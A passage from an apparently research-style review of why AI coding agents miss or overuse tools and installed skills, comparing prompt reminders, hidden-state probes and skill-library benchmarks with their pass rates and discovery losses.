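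Other explanations fit much of the same evidence. Supervised training on Claude Code sessions would teach the same tool shape without any reinforcement. Ordinary text might too, since newer models have probably been trained on more code and logs from coding agents, and options with names like `matchCase` are common in text editors. Ronacher's observations aren't enough to distinguish between these sources.

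Thinking may also contribute to the failures. Removing it from the history halved them, although the shorter prompt could also have had an effect. Yin and colleagues found that switching on a model's thinking mode made it more likely to misuse unsuitable tools.

The structure of Pi's tool is difficult. The model has to write several lines of code as a quoted string inside a list, and the stray fields appear where that string ends and the model must either close the bracket or continue with a comma. This explains where the error occurs but not why the generations differ, because the older models had to write the same structure. A change in how Anthropic's servers generate calls for newer models could explain the difference, but outsiders could not observe such a change.

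OpenAI's Codex models are the closest thing to a comparison group. Ronacher tested every one he had access to, which excluded version 5.6, and none showed a similar decline. OpenAI also has its own coding harness. If it trains its models heavily in that harness, such training alone is not enough to cause the fault. The cause must then be something more specific, such as how tolerant the harness is or how much its edit tool differs from Pi's.

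OpenAI's published format complicates the comparison because it lets a model mark the content of a call as JSON, and the server can then restrict the output to valid JSON. This restriction alone would not prevent the fault, since a stray field is still valid JSON, but a stricter one that followed the tool's definition would hide it. The two companies' models also differ in so many ways that comparing their behaviour cannot identify the cause.

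Researchers could test the claims separately with an open model. They could train two copies on the same tasks, one in a harness that discards unknown fields and the other in a harness that rejects them, and then give both copies an edit tool like Pi's. They could test the other half of the hypothesis by varying the shape of the edit tool during training.

### What strict enforcement can fix

A language model generates a tool call one token at a time, choosing from a list of possible tokens, each with a probability. Strict enforcement removes the tokens that would break the tool's schema before the model chooses. After finishing `newText`, the model can close the bracket but cannot start a field called `requireUnique`. This works regardless of why the model favours the extra field, so its success in Pi doesn't support any of the explanations.

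Strict mode forces tool calls to match a schema, but Anthropic rejects requests whose tool definitions are too complex for it. Ronacher thinks this is why Claude Code doesn't use strict mode. Restricting the output can also reduce its quality. And the schema only governs a call's form, so a call can match it and still name the wrong file.

More importantly for the question of unused tools, enforcement begins after the model has decided to make a call. In the failed sessions, the newer Claude models chose the right tool at the right moment and supplied the right text. They made mistakes only in forming the call, so these errors don't count as misses and don't show whether newer models overlook more tools than older ones. Such errors could still lead to misses if a developer trained a model in a harness that rejected many of its calls. Choi and colleagues found that small models called tools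 less as training went on when their code often failed to run.

Models are less likely to make this kind of error with skills because the call that opens a skill is simple, but a schema cannot make a model open one.

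## Tests on fixed models: instructions, reminders and internal signals

Adding a sentence to the prompt can often make a model open a skill, which a schema cannot do. Several developers and research groups have tested this kind of change by keeping the model fixed and varying only its instructions. If a model ignores a skill by default but opens it after a reminder, it has the ability to open skills but not the habit. If it opens the skill and still fails, the problem is in a later step.

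### Telling an agent to read the documentation

In January 2026 Vercel compared four set-ups on the same Next.js tasks. The index in the last row was stored in `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions that the harness adds to every prompt.

| Set-up | Overall pass rate | Builds | Passes style checks | Passes tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 53% | 84% | 95% | 63% |
| Skill | 53% | 84% | 89% | 58% |
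| Skill plus an instruction to use it | 79% | 95% | 100% | 84% |
| Index of the documentation in the prompt | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When the skill was only installed, agents did not open it in 56% of cases and passed no more tasks than agents without documentation. An instruction to explore the project and then open the skill raised use above 95% and the pass rate to 79%, so the agents were evidently able to open the skill and benefit from it.

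Vercel does not name the model or give the number of tasks. Every percentage in the table is consistent with a suite of 19 tasks. With that many, the instruction would have led to five more tasks passed, and the drop in tests from 63% to 58% would be a single task. The 56% figure does not match a whole number of tasks out of 19, so Vercel may have calculated it over repeated attempts or an earlier version of the suite.

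Agents opened the skill unprompted in 44% of cases, but the pass rate did not change. With the instruction, they opened it in nearly every case and the pass rate rose by 26 points, so 44% use might have raised it by about 12 points, or two tasks. The absence of a two-task gain could be due to chance, or agents may have opened the skill mostly on tasks they would have passed anyway.

Opening the skill did not guarantee success either. With use above 95% and a pass rate of 79%, agents must have opened it and failed in at least 16% of cases. The order of work also mattered. When an instruction told the agent that it must invoke the skill, without mentioning the project, the agent read the documentation first and overlooked the surrounding code. On one task it wrote the page correctly but did not make a necessary change to the configuration file. An agent that began by exploring the project made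 both changes.

Vercel attributes the index's perfect score partly to the agent not having to decide whether to look something up, since the information is already in the prompt. But the index only lists where the documents are, and the agent still has to open them. A later commit message from the Next.js project, displayed on the code-review site SemanticDiff, describes agents ignoring the index. The test prompt asked the agent to log every request to the console, which in version 16 requires a file named `proxy.ts` that the prompt didn't mention. With the index's original wording, no attempt passed. With a sterner order to read the documents, 20–40% passed, and with a warning that what the model remembers is wrong, six out of six did. Six attempts is a small sample, but the result suggests that agents skip the documentation when they already have a plausible answer from memory. The announcement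 of Next.js 16.2 similarly says that agents often fail to recognise when they should search.

The perfect score also depended on the model. Next.js' *AI Agent Evaluations* lists March 2026 results for twelve models on 21 tasks. All twelve did better with the documentation. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 71% to 100%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 57% to 86%, and Kimi K2.5 from 19% to only 52%.

### Asking for a decision on every skill

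Vercel's instruction named the one skill the agent needed. A more general reminder has to work whichever skill applies, and even when none does. The web developer Scott Spence tested several such reminders on Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, in *Measuring Claude Code Skill Activation With Sandboxed Evals*. He installed four skills about Svelte, another web framework, and wrote 22 prompts that each matched one of them. In most set-ups, a hook (a script that Claude Code runs whenever the user sends a prompt) added some text.

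| Text added to the prompt | Right skill opened, first run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 22 | 11 of 22 |
| One-line reminder to use matching skills | 13 of 22 | 11 of 22 |
| Order to write yes or no for each skill, then open every "yes" | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| List of matching skills, chosen by a smaller model | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 |

Every skill Sonnet opened in the first run was the right one. It could therefore match prompts to skills, but it failed earlier, when it had to notice that a skill might help or decide to look. The one-line reminder hardly reduced these failures. The yes-or-no check makes the model compare the prompt with every description, and Spence thinks that writing "yes" also commits it to the next step.

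The way an instruction is delivered may matter as well as its wording. Spence gave similar instructions through a different kind of hook built into Claude Code, and Sonnet opened the right skill on only 12 prompts in one run and 9 in the other. He guesses that the model gives text from that hook less weight.

All 22 prompts needed a skill and could not test for needless calls, so Spence added 24 harder ones. Some were ambiguous, some needed several skills, and five needed none. With the yes-or-no check, Sonnet handled 18 of the 24 correctly, including all five that needed no skill. With the smaller model's list, it handled 16 correctly, including only one of those five. On the other 19, it handled 13 correctly with the check and 15 with the list. A gap of two prompts means little, but it fits the usual trade-off between missed skills and needless calls. Spence did not run the harder set without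 a hook, so it is unclear whether the check made needless calls more or less common than they are by default.

Spence also limited Claude to one turn and to the skill tool, and stopped it after 20 seconds. The test therefore counted a miss even if Claude would have read some code first and opened the skill a minute later. He did not grade the answers, so some of the unopened skills may have been unnecessary. The test used only 22 prompts, so any rate it gives is a rough estimate.

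Spence's *How to Make Claude Code Skills Activate Reliably* describes an earlier test that simulated Claude Code with the smaller Haiku 4.5. The yes-or-no check succeeded in 84% of 50 attempts. Spence gives 20% for the one-line reminder, although his results for the five prompts average 40%. The check worked every time on three prompts but only 40% of the time on one that called for two skills, a request for a server file to handle a contact form.

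Spence reports in *How to Make Claude Code Follow Hook Instructions* (March 2026) that after months of daily use, Claude had begun to skip the check despite the remedy. Repeating the order in his standing instructions partly fixed this. This is one developer's experience, and the model, the harness or his own set-up could have changed over those months.

### Misses that depend on the wording

Sonnet's misses without a hook followed a pattern. Spence sorted the prompts by how directly they named their subject:

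| Kind of prompt | Example | Skill opened without a hook |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a keyword | "How do I use $state in Svelte 5?" | About 100% |
| Generic wording | "How do form actions work in SvelteKit?" | About 20–40% |
| Describes a symptom | "My component re-renders too much" | About 0% |

Haiku's results with the one-line reminder were similar. It succeeded every time on a prompt that mentioned runes and `$state`, 90% of the time on one that asked for a `query()` remote function, and at most 10% of the time on the other three. If this holds generally, skills will work least often for the people who need them most, because a user who doesn't know the right term can only describe the symptom.

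Spence concludes that Claude decides whether to open a skill by something close to keyword matching, but his own list of failures doesn't entirely fit. Prompts about `$derived` and `$effect` were among the ones Sonnet missed most often, yet both terms are as distinctive as `$state`, and his summary of the skill mentions all three. Sonnet may instead have opened skills for features it knew less about. Remote functions are a recent addition to Svelte's tools, while form actions are older and a model may explain them well from memory. But that doesn't explain the difference between `$state` and `$derived` either. Grading the answers Sonnet gives without the skills would show which misses mattered.

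In *Skill Roulette*, Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) published a plan for a much larger experiment on wording before collecting results. It covers 20,400 trials with two models in four harnesses. One part rewrites the same task in five ways, for example by giving only the symptom, naming a technique or adding urgency. A second part varies the strength of the instruction, from none at all to an order to use a particular skill by name. This second part runs every version with and without the relevant skill installed, so it will count irrelevant openings as well as useful ones. Both parts will use a skill description that gets the agent to open the skill about half the time, so that the rate has room to rise or fall.

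### Longer sessions and larger samples

Vercel and Spence both tested models with single prompts. Codeminer42's *Your AI Skills Setup Is Probably Wrong* objects that real users work in longer sessions, where a model might get into the habit of using skills. Codeminer42 sells software development services, and its business doesn't depend on whether skills work well, though the article advertises the firm. Codeminer42 ran Opus 4.6 through five coding sessions of three or four requests each. In one, the user asks for an email validator, extends it to international addresses, reports a bug and then asks for a tidier structure. The skills described ways of working, such as writing tests before code.

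Across all five sessions, Opus opened a skill once when the skills were merely installed, five times with a one-line hint in the standing instructions, and ten times with a script that added a forceful instruction to use skills at the start of the session. The article divides these counts by 15 requests but lists 17 per set-up, so the rates are about 6%, 29% and 59%. The remaining requests were not all misses, because an opened skill stays in the conversation and a request that continued the same work often needed no new one. Opus mostly opened a new skill when the kind of work changed, for example from coding to debugging.

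The article also checked whether Opus wrote tests before code on four occasions that called for it. Opus did so once with plain skills and all four times with the insistent script. It also did so all four times without skills, when the guidelines were in the standing instructions. The skills could therefore change how agents worked, and agents that did not open them mostly did not follow the practice they described.

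Tessl ran a far larger test. In *A Proposed Framework For Evaluating Skills*, Shaposhnikov (2026) reports that Claude Code opened the relevant skill on 929 of 2,286 tasks (41%) when left to decide for itself, and on 2,240 (98%) when the prompt said that a suitable skill must be available and told Claude Code to always use it. Tessl runs a registry of skills and sells tools for evaluating them, so it benefits from a finding that skills are valuable but often go unused.

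The 41% is probably worse than the figure would be in ordinary use, for two reasons. First, Tessl generated the tasks from the skills and discarded those that gave away a skill's instructions, which may also have removed tasks whose wording would have prompted the agent to open the skill. Second, the grading measured whether the agent followed the skill's guidance, such as using its preferred library, rather than whether the solution worked, so an agent that solved a task another way would score badly even if its user would have been satisfied.

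Shaposhnikov blames unclear descriptions for most of the unopened skills, and also calls on model developers to improve post-training. The 98% result shows that a vague description seldom stopped Claude from opening a skill once it was told that one applied. But the forcing instruction, like Vercel's, meant that the model didn't have to judge relevance itself. Of the reminders here, only Spence's yes-or-no check left that judgement to the model and was also tested on prompts that needed no skill. It is therefore the best evidence that a model can judge relevance well but doesn't do so by default, although it rests on few prompts.

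Some models use skills without a reminder. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) gave 83 skills to agents looking for flaws in blockchain programs. In Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, GPT-5.5 opened skills in all 40 audits and DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened them in none. DeepSeek's model also opened almost no skills in other harnesses. The paper attributes the difference to the models' ability to follow instructions. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI, which makes both GPT-5.5 and Codex, trained the model to use skills there.

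### Signs of need inside the model

Researchers can test the use of calculators and search engines more thoroughly than the use of skills, because they can generate thousands of short tasks and check which ones a model solves unaided. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 18 kinds of task in easy, medium and hard versions. An easy task might be to add 20 and 20 or name the capital of France, and a hard one to multiply two twelve-digit numbers or give a fact about an invented organisation.

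By default, six open models each made between about 2,100 and 4,400 tool calls on 2,250 tasks. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on the 750 easy tasks alone, though it solves about three quarters of such tasks without tools. Sun and colleagues count this as overuse, along with Qwen3-1.7B's 864 calls on the easy tasks. The Qwen example is weaker, because this small model solves only 37% of easy tasks without tools and needed many of those calls.

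They then told the models that tools were expensive and to use them sparingly. Averaged over the six models, this removed 0.35 calls per hard task and cost 11 percentage points of accuracy there. The averages hide large differences between models, as the first two columns of results show (accuracy, then total calls):

| Model | Default | "Use sparingly" | Guided by internal signal |
|---|---|---|---|
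| Qwen3-14B | 93.7% / 2,211 | 77.3% / 1,020 | 92.4% / 1,227 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.1% / 2,404 | 93.3% / 1,912 | 90.1% / 1,155 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5% / 3,708 | 81.4% / 2,868 | 69.7% / 2,381 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.1% / 4,377 | 84.2% / 3,431 | 88.3% / 2,871 |

Qwen3-14B dropped many calls it needed. The two Llama models dropped hundreds of calls and became slightly more accurate, so the instruction mostly removed calls they didn't need. Asking for calls "only if necessary" changed little for most models.

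Sun and colleagues also asked models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting, which resembles Spence's check. For Qwen3-14B, this cut calls by 28% and accuracy by less than two percentage points. The Llama models wrote that they would call a tool but then never produced a valid call, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%.

The last column of the table comes from a different approach, which uses the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes a prompt. Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the hidden states just before the answer whether the model would fail without a tool. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the probe ranked them correctly 89–96% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers then used the probe's prediction to write the first sentence of the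 model's answer, which stated either that it could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool, and the model continued from there. Tool calls fell by 38% on average. Accuracy fell by 1.7 points on average, but it rose by five points for Llama-3.3-70B and fell by ten for Llama-3.1-8B.

On tasks that required three linked steps, the same method reduced calls for all four Qwen models but increased them for the two Llama models, which had been making too few. Llama-3.3-70B went from about two calls per task by default to about four with the probe's sentence, and its accuracy rose from 62.4% to 80.3%.

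The paper's title says that agents "already know" when to call tools, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. A probe can predict from the hidden states whether a tool is needed, but it may partly be detecting features visible in the prompt, such as twelve-digit numbers and invented names. Sun and colleagues concede that they have not ruled this out. When they applied the probe to ordinary research questions without retraining it, it ranked pairs correctly only 67–80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) trained similar probes on GPT-OSS and Gemma, and these missed about a quarter of the steps that required a tool.

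Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, measured both errors separately. They had each model attempt every question ten times without tools and counted a tool as necessary if any attempt failed. Their counts give these rates:

| Model | Arithmetic: misses | Arithmetic: needless calls | Factual questions: misses | Factual questions: needless calls |
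|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24% | 45% | 68% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 70% | 15% | 60% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 14% | 57% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75% | 31% | 74% | 17% |

A model that is right nine times out of ten still counts as needing the tool, so the miss rates are probably somewhat overstated. Even so, Qwen3-8B called the calculator for nearly half the sums it could do alone and did not use the search engine for two thirds of the factual questions it could not reliably answer.

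Cheng and colleagues then traced where the errors arose in two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In most of these errors, a probe correctly predicted from the hidden states whether the model needed the tool, but the model did the opposite, even when the probe's prediction was confident. Forcing the model to follow the probe cut Qwen3-8B's errors on new arithmetic problems from 42% to 9%, and on factual questions from 30% to 20%. Arithmetic again has an advantage, because the difficulty is visible in the expression. The experiment measured whether the decisions about tool use matched the labels, not whether the answers improved.

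### Why some tests find overuse and others find misses

Sun and colleagues describe models that call tools too readily, while agents in the tests with skills left useful instructions unread. The tests differ in several ways that could explain both results.

A request to compute something closely matches a calculator's definition, and the task offers little else to do. A coding agent with a skill might be asked to "add retry to this HTTP client", which it can start on immediately, and nothing in the request mentions a way of working. The model also sees the calculator's full definition but only a line or two about the skill. A calculator returns one number, whereas a skill may add thousands of tokens of instructions before any work gets done. Whether models respond to that difference in length is unknown, but if training discouraged long sessions, it would discourage using skills more than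 using calculators.

The choice of tasks affects the results just as much. Sun and colleagues deliberately made a third of their tasks easy, which gave models ample opportunity to make needless tool calls. Nearly all the prompts in the skill tests called for a skill, so the main possible error was failing to use one. Cheng and colleagues used both kinds of question and found both errors in every model. The same model can therefore overuse tools on some questions and fail to use them when needed on others, so it may be wrong to describe it as generally too eager or too reluctant to use them.

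### What training would have to change

Sonnet 4.5 could already choose the right skill and open it. Training would mainly have to make it check for a relevant skill without a reminder, including when the user describes only a symptom. Making calls more common would not be enough, because for Qwen3-8B this would reduce missed calls on factual questions but add needless ones on arithmetic. A penalty on calls would reduce the needless calls but increase the misses. The training tasks would have to include both questions that need a tool and questions that don't, with a reward that distinguishes them.

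The unaided rate of about 50% in Spence's results seems to be an average of prompts where Sonnet nearly always opened the skill and others where it almost never did. That would make reinforcement learning harder than a 50% rate on every prompt would, because fewer groups of rollouts would include both choices to compare. If the rates were 99% and 1%, only about 15% of groups of 16 rollouts would include both, by the earlier calculation. Adding the yes-or-no check to some rollouts would supply the missing cases where the model opens the skill. The developer would then have to train the model to act the same way without the check, or it might learn to look for skills only when reminded.

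Fine-tuning on examples of good decisions may not be enough to teach a model when to call a tool. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 900 examples in which the model answered directly when it could manage alone and called a tool when it couldn't. Accuracy rose by two or three points, but only one of the three models made fewer calls. With 6,000 examples, Qwen3-4B made slightly more calls than before. Other training methods might do better, and the experiment did not try reinforcement learning.

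The tests that only changed the prompt cannot show how the habits arose. An agent that ignores a skill until reminded might have had no practice with skills in post-training. It might have practised on tasks it could solve without them, so opening them brought no extra reward, or it might have learned to avoid calls because they were penalised. A reminder could work in all three cases. The internal signals are equally ambiguous, because a model could acquire them from general text before any post-training. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to run the same prompts and probes on versions of one model saved before and after reinforcement learning.

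## Benchmarks that give agents a library of skills

An agent in daily use may have dozens or hundreds of skills installed, most of them irrelevant to any given task. In their small tests, practitioners installed only a few skills and mostly counted how often the agent opened them. Several benchmarks from 2026 use whole libraries and measure how much of a skill's benefit remains when the agent has to find the skill itself.

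### Separating content from discovery

Suppose an agent completes 40% of its tasks without skills and 42% with a library of 200 skills. The skills may be poor, or they may be good but the agent rarely finds the right one. Testing the agent again with skills that a person has picked for each task can separate these explanations. If it then completes 60%, the right skills add 20 percentage points, and the agent loses 18 of them when it chooses for itself. If it completes only 43%, choosing better would add about one point.

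Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SkillBuffBench*, set out the clearest design of this kind. Each agent attempts every task with no skills, with skills that a person selected, and with an installed library from which it must choose. The prompt is identical each time and never names a skill. The discovery loss is the difference between the last two average scores:

$$\text{discovery loss} = P_{\text{selected}} - P_{\text{library}}$$

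Discovery loss should be reported alongside the score without skills. A model that never opens any skill has a discovery loss of zero, because it ignores the selected skills as well.

The plan tests each of 11 models in each of four harnesses, so that a difference between two models cannot come from their harnesses. Every combination runs both with and without the agent's memory, since notes from an earlier attempt could serve the same purpose as a skill. The plan calls for 3,168 runs in all, with a log of which skills the harness offered and which the agent loaded. The November 2026 version gives no results by model or harness, because the runs were still in progress. It also has only four tasks, such as identifying a crystal from its X-ray diffraction pattern. Dong and colleagues will estimate uncertainty by resampling the tasks, but four tasks allow only 35 different resamples, so small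 differences between models will be hard to establish until the suite grows.

### What the right skills are worth

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) measured the value of content on a much larger scale. Its latest version tests 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, each with its own skills. The skills raised the average pass rate by 16.6 points, from 33.9% to 50.5%. In OpenHands, an open-source harness, the gain ranged from 4.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 25.7 for GLM 5.1.

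One task is to identify river stations at risk of flooding. Without skills, agents improvised thresholds or fitted the wrong distribution, and passed 1.9% of runs. With a skill that specifies the distribution the US Geological Survey uses and the function calls for fitting it, they passed 68.5%. Across fields, the gains from skills were largest in natural science (28.8 points) and much smaller in software engineering (11.6), where models can already carry out more of the usual procedures unaided. Practitioners have mostly tested for unopened skills in web programming, where leaving a skill unopened may lower performance relatively little.

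SkillsBench probably overstates how much an ordinary skill helps. Li and colleagues rejected skills that contained a task's answer, but the remaining skills still fit their tasks closely. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a flood task whose three skills together nearly amount to a step-by-step solution.

### When the agent has to choose and search

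Liu and colleagues took 84 of the SkillsBench tasks and made the skills progressively harder to find. They tested Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, Kimi K2.5 in Terminus-2 and Qwen3.5-397B in Qwen-Code. In the hardest conditions, the agent searched a collection of 34,198 public skills and kept five. The table shows the pass rate, then the share of runs in which the agent opened at least one skill.

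| Access to skills | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |
| Right skills, with an order to open them all | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
| Right skills, agent decides | 51.2% / 62.2% | 38.9% / 86.1% | 31.6% / 73.8% |
| Search, right skills in the collection | 40.1% / 44.4% | 33.5% / 69.7% | 26.7% / 65.5% |
| Search, right skills removed | 38.4% / 16.3% | 19.8% / 37.7% | 19.7% / 54.8% |

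The discovery loss is the gap between the third and fourth rows, which is 11.1 points for Claude, 5.4 for Kimi and 4.9 for Qwen. Qwen has the smallest gap, but it had already lost 9.6 points by making poor use of skills that someone had picked for it. Measured from the row where models were told to open everything, Claude loses 15.3 points and Qwen loses 14.5, most of which a benchmark without that row would have missed.

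In an intermediate test, Liu and colleagues left the right skills in place and added irrelevant ones, for a total of five. Claude's pass rate fell from 51.2% to 43.5%, and the share of runs in which it opened all the right skills fell from 49% to 31%. Having to choose among five skills therefore accounts for about 7.7 of the 11.1 points Claude lost in total, and having to search for skills accounts for the other 3.4. Qwen's pass rate rose slightly in the same test, from 31.6% to 33.7%. Each figure comes from 252 runs, three per task, so differences of two or three points could be chance.

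The best search method let the agent write several queries and inspect the results, but Claude's five candidates still contained only 65.5% of the right skills on average. Claude could not have opened the others however good its judgement was, so a discovery loss measured this way depends on the search engine as well as the model.

Kimi opened skills much more often than Claude did, and ordering it to open them barely changed its results. Liu and colleagues attribute Kimi's high rate to the harness, but they ran each model in only one harness, so the cause may equally be the model.

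### What happens as the library grows

Song and Wei (2026), in *More Skills, Worse Agents?*, compared libraries of 52, 102 and 202 skills with a library containing only the skills that helped on the task. They report that the 202-skill library cut the pass rate by "21%", meaning 21 percentage points. Their breakdown of the runs implies a fall from roughly 47% to 27%, a relative decline of more than 40%.

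The drop was 26 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 15 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a larger model. They went wrong in different ways:

| Model and library | Opened only helpful skills | Opened an unhelpful skill | Opened none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, helpful skills only | 80.9% | 0% | 19.1% |
| Haiku 4.5, 202 skills | 29.3% | 4.8% | 65.9% |
| Sonnet 4.6, helpful skills only | 97.5% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Sonnet 4.6, 202 skills | 81.4% | 14.0% | 4.5% |

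Haiku mostly stopped opening skills, while Sonnet kept opening them but picked a wrong one more often. For example, on a task that involved counting coins in a Mario video, agents repeatedly opened `video-frame-extraction`, whose description was closer to the request than the descriptions of the task's own skills were.

Song and Wei call this effect skill shadowing, and separate it from the burden of a longer prompt. They write the pass rate as

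$$P = \pi_o\rho_o + \pi_m\rho_m + \pi_n\rho_n$$

where each $\pi$ is the share of runs in which the agent opened only helpful skills ($o$), at least one unhelpful skill ($m$) or none ($n$), and each $\rho$ is the pass rate in those runs. Shadowing is the part of the drop that comes from changes in the shares. With the full library, Haiku passed 34% of runs in which it opened only helpful skills and 3% of those in which it opened none. Moving about half of all runs from the first group to the second costs roughly 17 points. The other nine points come from lower pass rates within each group. Even when Haiku opened only helpful skills, it passed 43% of runs with the small library and 34% with the large one.

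Song and Wei conclude that poor selection is the main bottleneck. This holds for Haiku, but selection accounts for only about 4 of the 15 points for Sonnet, and the estimates are too uncertain to determine what caused the rest. The two models also ran on partly different tasks, because Song and Wei kept a task for a model only if each of the task's skills raised that model's pass rate by at least four points.

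This choice of tasks may explain why Jiang and colleagues, who did not restrict theirs to tasks where skills helped, found almost no harm from larger libraries. As their pool grew from 5 skills to 100, the share of opened skills that belonged to the task fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, but success rose from 36.4% to 39.3%. Another possible reason is that their agents opened many skills at a time and, with 100 available, still reached more than half of the right ones.

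A large enough library has too many skill descriptions to fit in a prompt. In *SKILLBROWSER*, Ye, Jiang and Guo (2026) used SRA-Bench, a set of problems in fields such as logic, mathematics and medical calculation that comes with 26,262 skills. They first put only some of the descriptions in the prompt. When the number of descriptions rose from four to 512, the share of theorem questions for which Qwen3.6-Plus loaded the right skill fell from 71.2% to 7.1%.

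### When leaving a skill closed is right

Ye and colleagues' own system, SkillBrowser, gives the model one skill that explains how to search the collection, instead of listing the skills in the prompt. The model decides whether and when to use it. To judge those decisions, Ye and colleagues ran each problem without skills and again with the skill that SRA-Bench assigns to it. They counted skills as helpful if the model solved the problem only with the skill, and as unnecessary if it solved the problem both times. This comparison is close to the strict test for a miss.

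| Model | Retrieved a skill where skills help | Retrieved a skill where unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 74.9% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 80.3% | 77.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 84.0% | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 30.3% | 45.1% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 43.4% |

GPT-5.4-mini failed to retrieve the right skill for at least 69.7% of the problems where skills help, and GLM-5.1 failed for at least 16%. The true rates are higher if some of the retrieved skills were wrong. But GLM-5.1 was hardly more selective, since it searched even more often on problems it could solve without skills. The figures pool four kinds of problem, and GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini seldom searched on logic and competition mathematics, so the type of problem may explain part of the pattern.

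Ye and colleagues compared SkillBrowser, which lets the model decide whether to search for skills, with a system that used the same search engine but pasted its results into every prompt. On problems where skills were unnecessary, pasting in the results lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 95.2% to 85.4%. GPT-5.4-mini got nearly the same number of correct answers overall with either system. When it decided for itself, it got about 38 fewer where skills help and about 40 more where they were unnecessary. The systems also wrote their search queries differently, so these differences don't come only from the decision to search.

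Claude also opened skills sparingly in Liu and colleagues' hardest condition, where the collection lacked the right ones, doing so in only 16.3% of runs. The researchers then had it attempt each task, rewrite the skills it had found to suit the task, and start again. This raised the share of runs in which it opened skills to 61.1%, but its pass rate stayed at about 38%. When the collection did contain the right skills, the same procedure raised Claude's pass rate from 40.1% to 48.2%. With this procedure, Kimi opened skills in 95.2% of runs, up from 69.7%, but its pass rate fell from 33.5% to 26.7%.

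Agents sometimes do worse with skills written for the task. In SkillsBench, the pass rate was lower with skills than without them on 13 of the 87 tasks. The largest drop was 7.4 points, or four of 54 runs, so some of the 13 drops may be due to chance. But Li and colleagues found plausible causes in the logs. Some skills prescribed a complex method where a simple one would have worked, and others required software that the agent could not debug.

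In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases systematically, using Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenCode, another open-source harness. They found 125 failures on tasks that the same agent completed with a different skill or with none. Only two involved a skill used outside its intended scope. In 86, the skill was on topic but led the agent to get part of the task wrong or leave it out. In one spreadsheet task, the agent loaded a skill and then calculated net exports as a fraction of GDP instead of the percentage the task asked for, so every value was a hundred times too small.

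These failures limit what better skill selection can achieve, because a harmful skill usually looks relevant and the model has to decide whether to open it before reading it. The study collected failures without estimating their frequency, so it cannot show how often not opening a skill would have been better. The successful run used no skill in only 38 of the 125 cases, and it used a different skill in the other 87.

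Skills can also slow an agent down without making it fail. Dong and colleagues found 182 cases in which the agent succeeded but used more tokens and time than in a comparison run, with at least one of the two more than doubling. The most common cause was excessive checking.

### Comparing model generations

Among these benchmarks, only SkillsBench compares successive models in one harness. The four models below all ran in OpenHands with only the right skills installed.

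| Model | Runs in which it opened a skill | Pass rate without skills | Pass rate with skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.3% | 42.1% | 53.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.9% | 45.7% | 54.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 70.5% | 18.1% | 34.9% |
| MiniMax M3 | 68.6% | 29.7% | 53.0% |

Opus 4.8 opened skills more often than its predecessor but gained less from having them, 8.4 points compared with 11.1. MiniMax M3 opened them about as often as M2.7 and gained more, 23.3 points compared with 16.8. Opus 4.8's extra openings may have helped little. Its pass rate, calculated from Li and colleagues' counts, was about half when it opened no skill and 54.5% when it opened one, though it may have skipped skills mainly on tasks it could already do.

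The harness can affect how often a model opens skills more than the model's generation does. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened skills in 54.0% of runs in OpenHands and in 90.4% in Google's Gemini CLI. This difference is nearly four times the one between the two Opus models.

The other studies cannot be used to compare generations of models. Liu and colleagues tested one model from each company, each in a different harness. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 differ in size as well as age, and so do the two Qwen models in Ye and colleagues' study. SkillBuffBench could eventually allow such comparisons, since its designers plan to add new models as companies release them. But they also run the latest version of each harness, so unless they rerun the older models, an improvement between generations could come from a harness update.

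Suppose someone does all this properly and finds that a newer model has a smaller discovery loss. Part of the reason may be that the model needs skills less. With invented figures:

| | No skills | Selected skills | Library | Discovery loss | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 30% | 60% | 45% | 15 points | 50% |
| Newer model | 55% | 65% | 60% | 5 points | 50% |

Both models keep exactly half of the benefit that the selected skills offer. The discovery loss is two thirds smaller for the newer model because the selected skills offer it less benefit to begin with.

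If the share kept also rises, the model has become better at finding skills or at using what it finds, but reinforcement learning is only one possible cause. Li and colleagues counted about two million public skills in the spring of 2026, up from 37,000 in January, so a newer model's general training text probably includes many more of them, possibly even the ones in the benchmark. Its developer may also have added supervised examples of agents opening skills, built a larger model that handles long lists better, or allowed more reasoning before each action. Companies usually change several of these things between releases, so a discovery loss measured on the finished models combines all their effects.

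## What is reported of successive model generations

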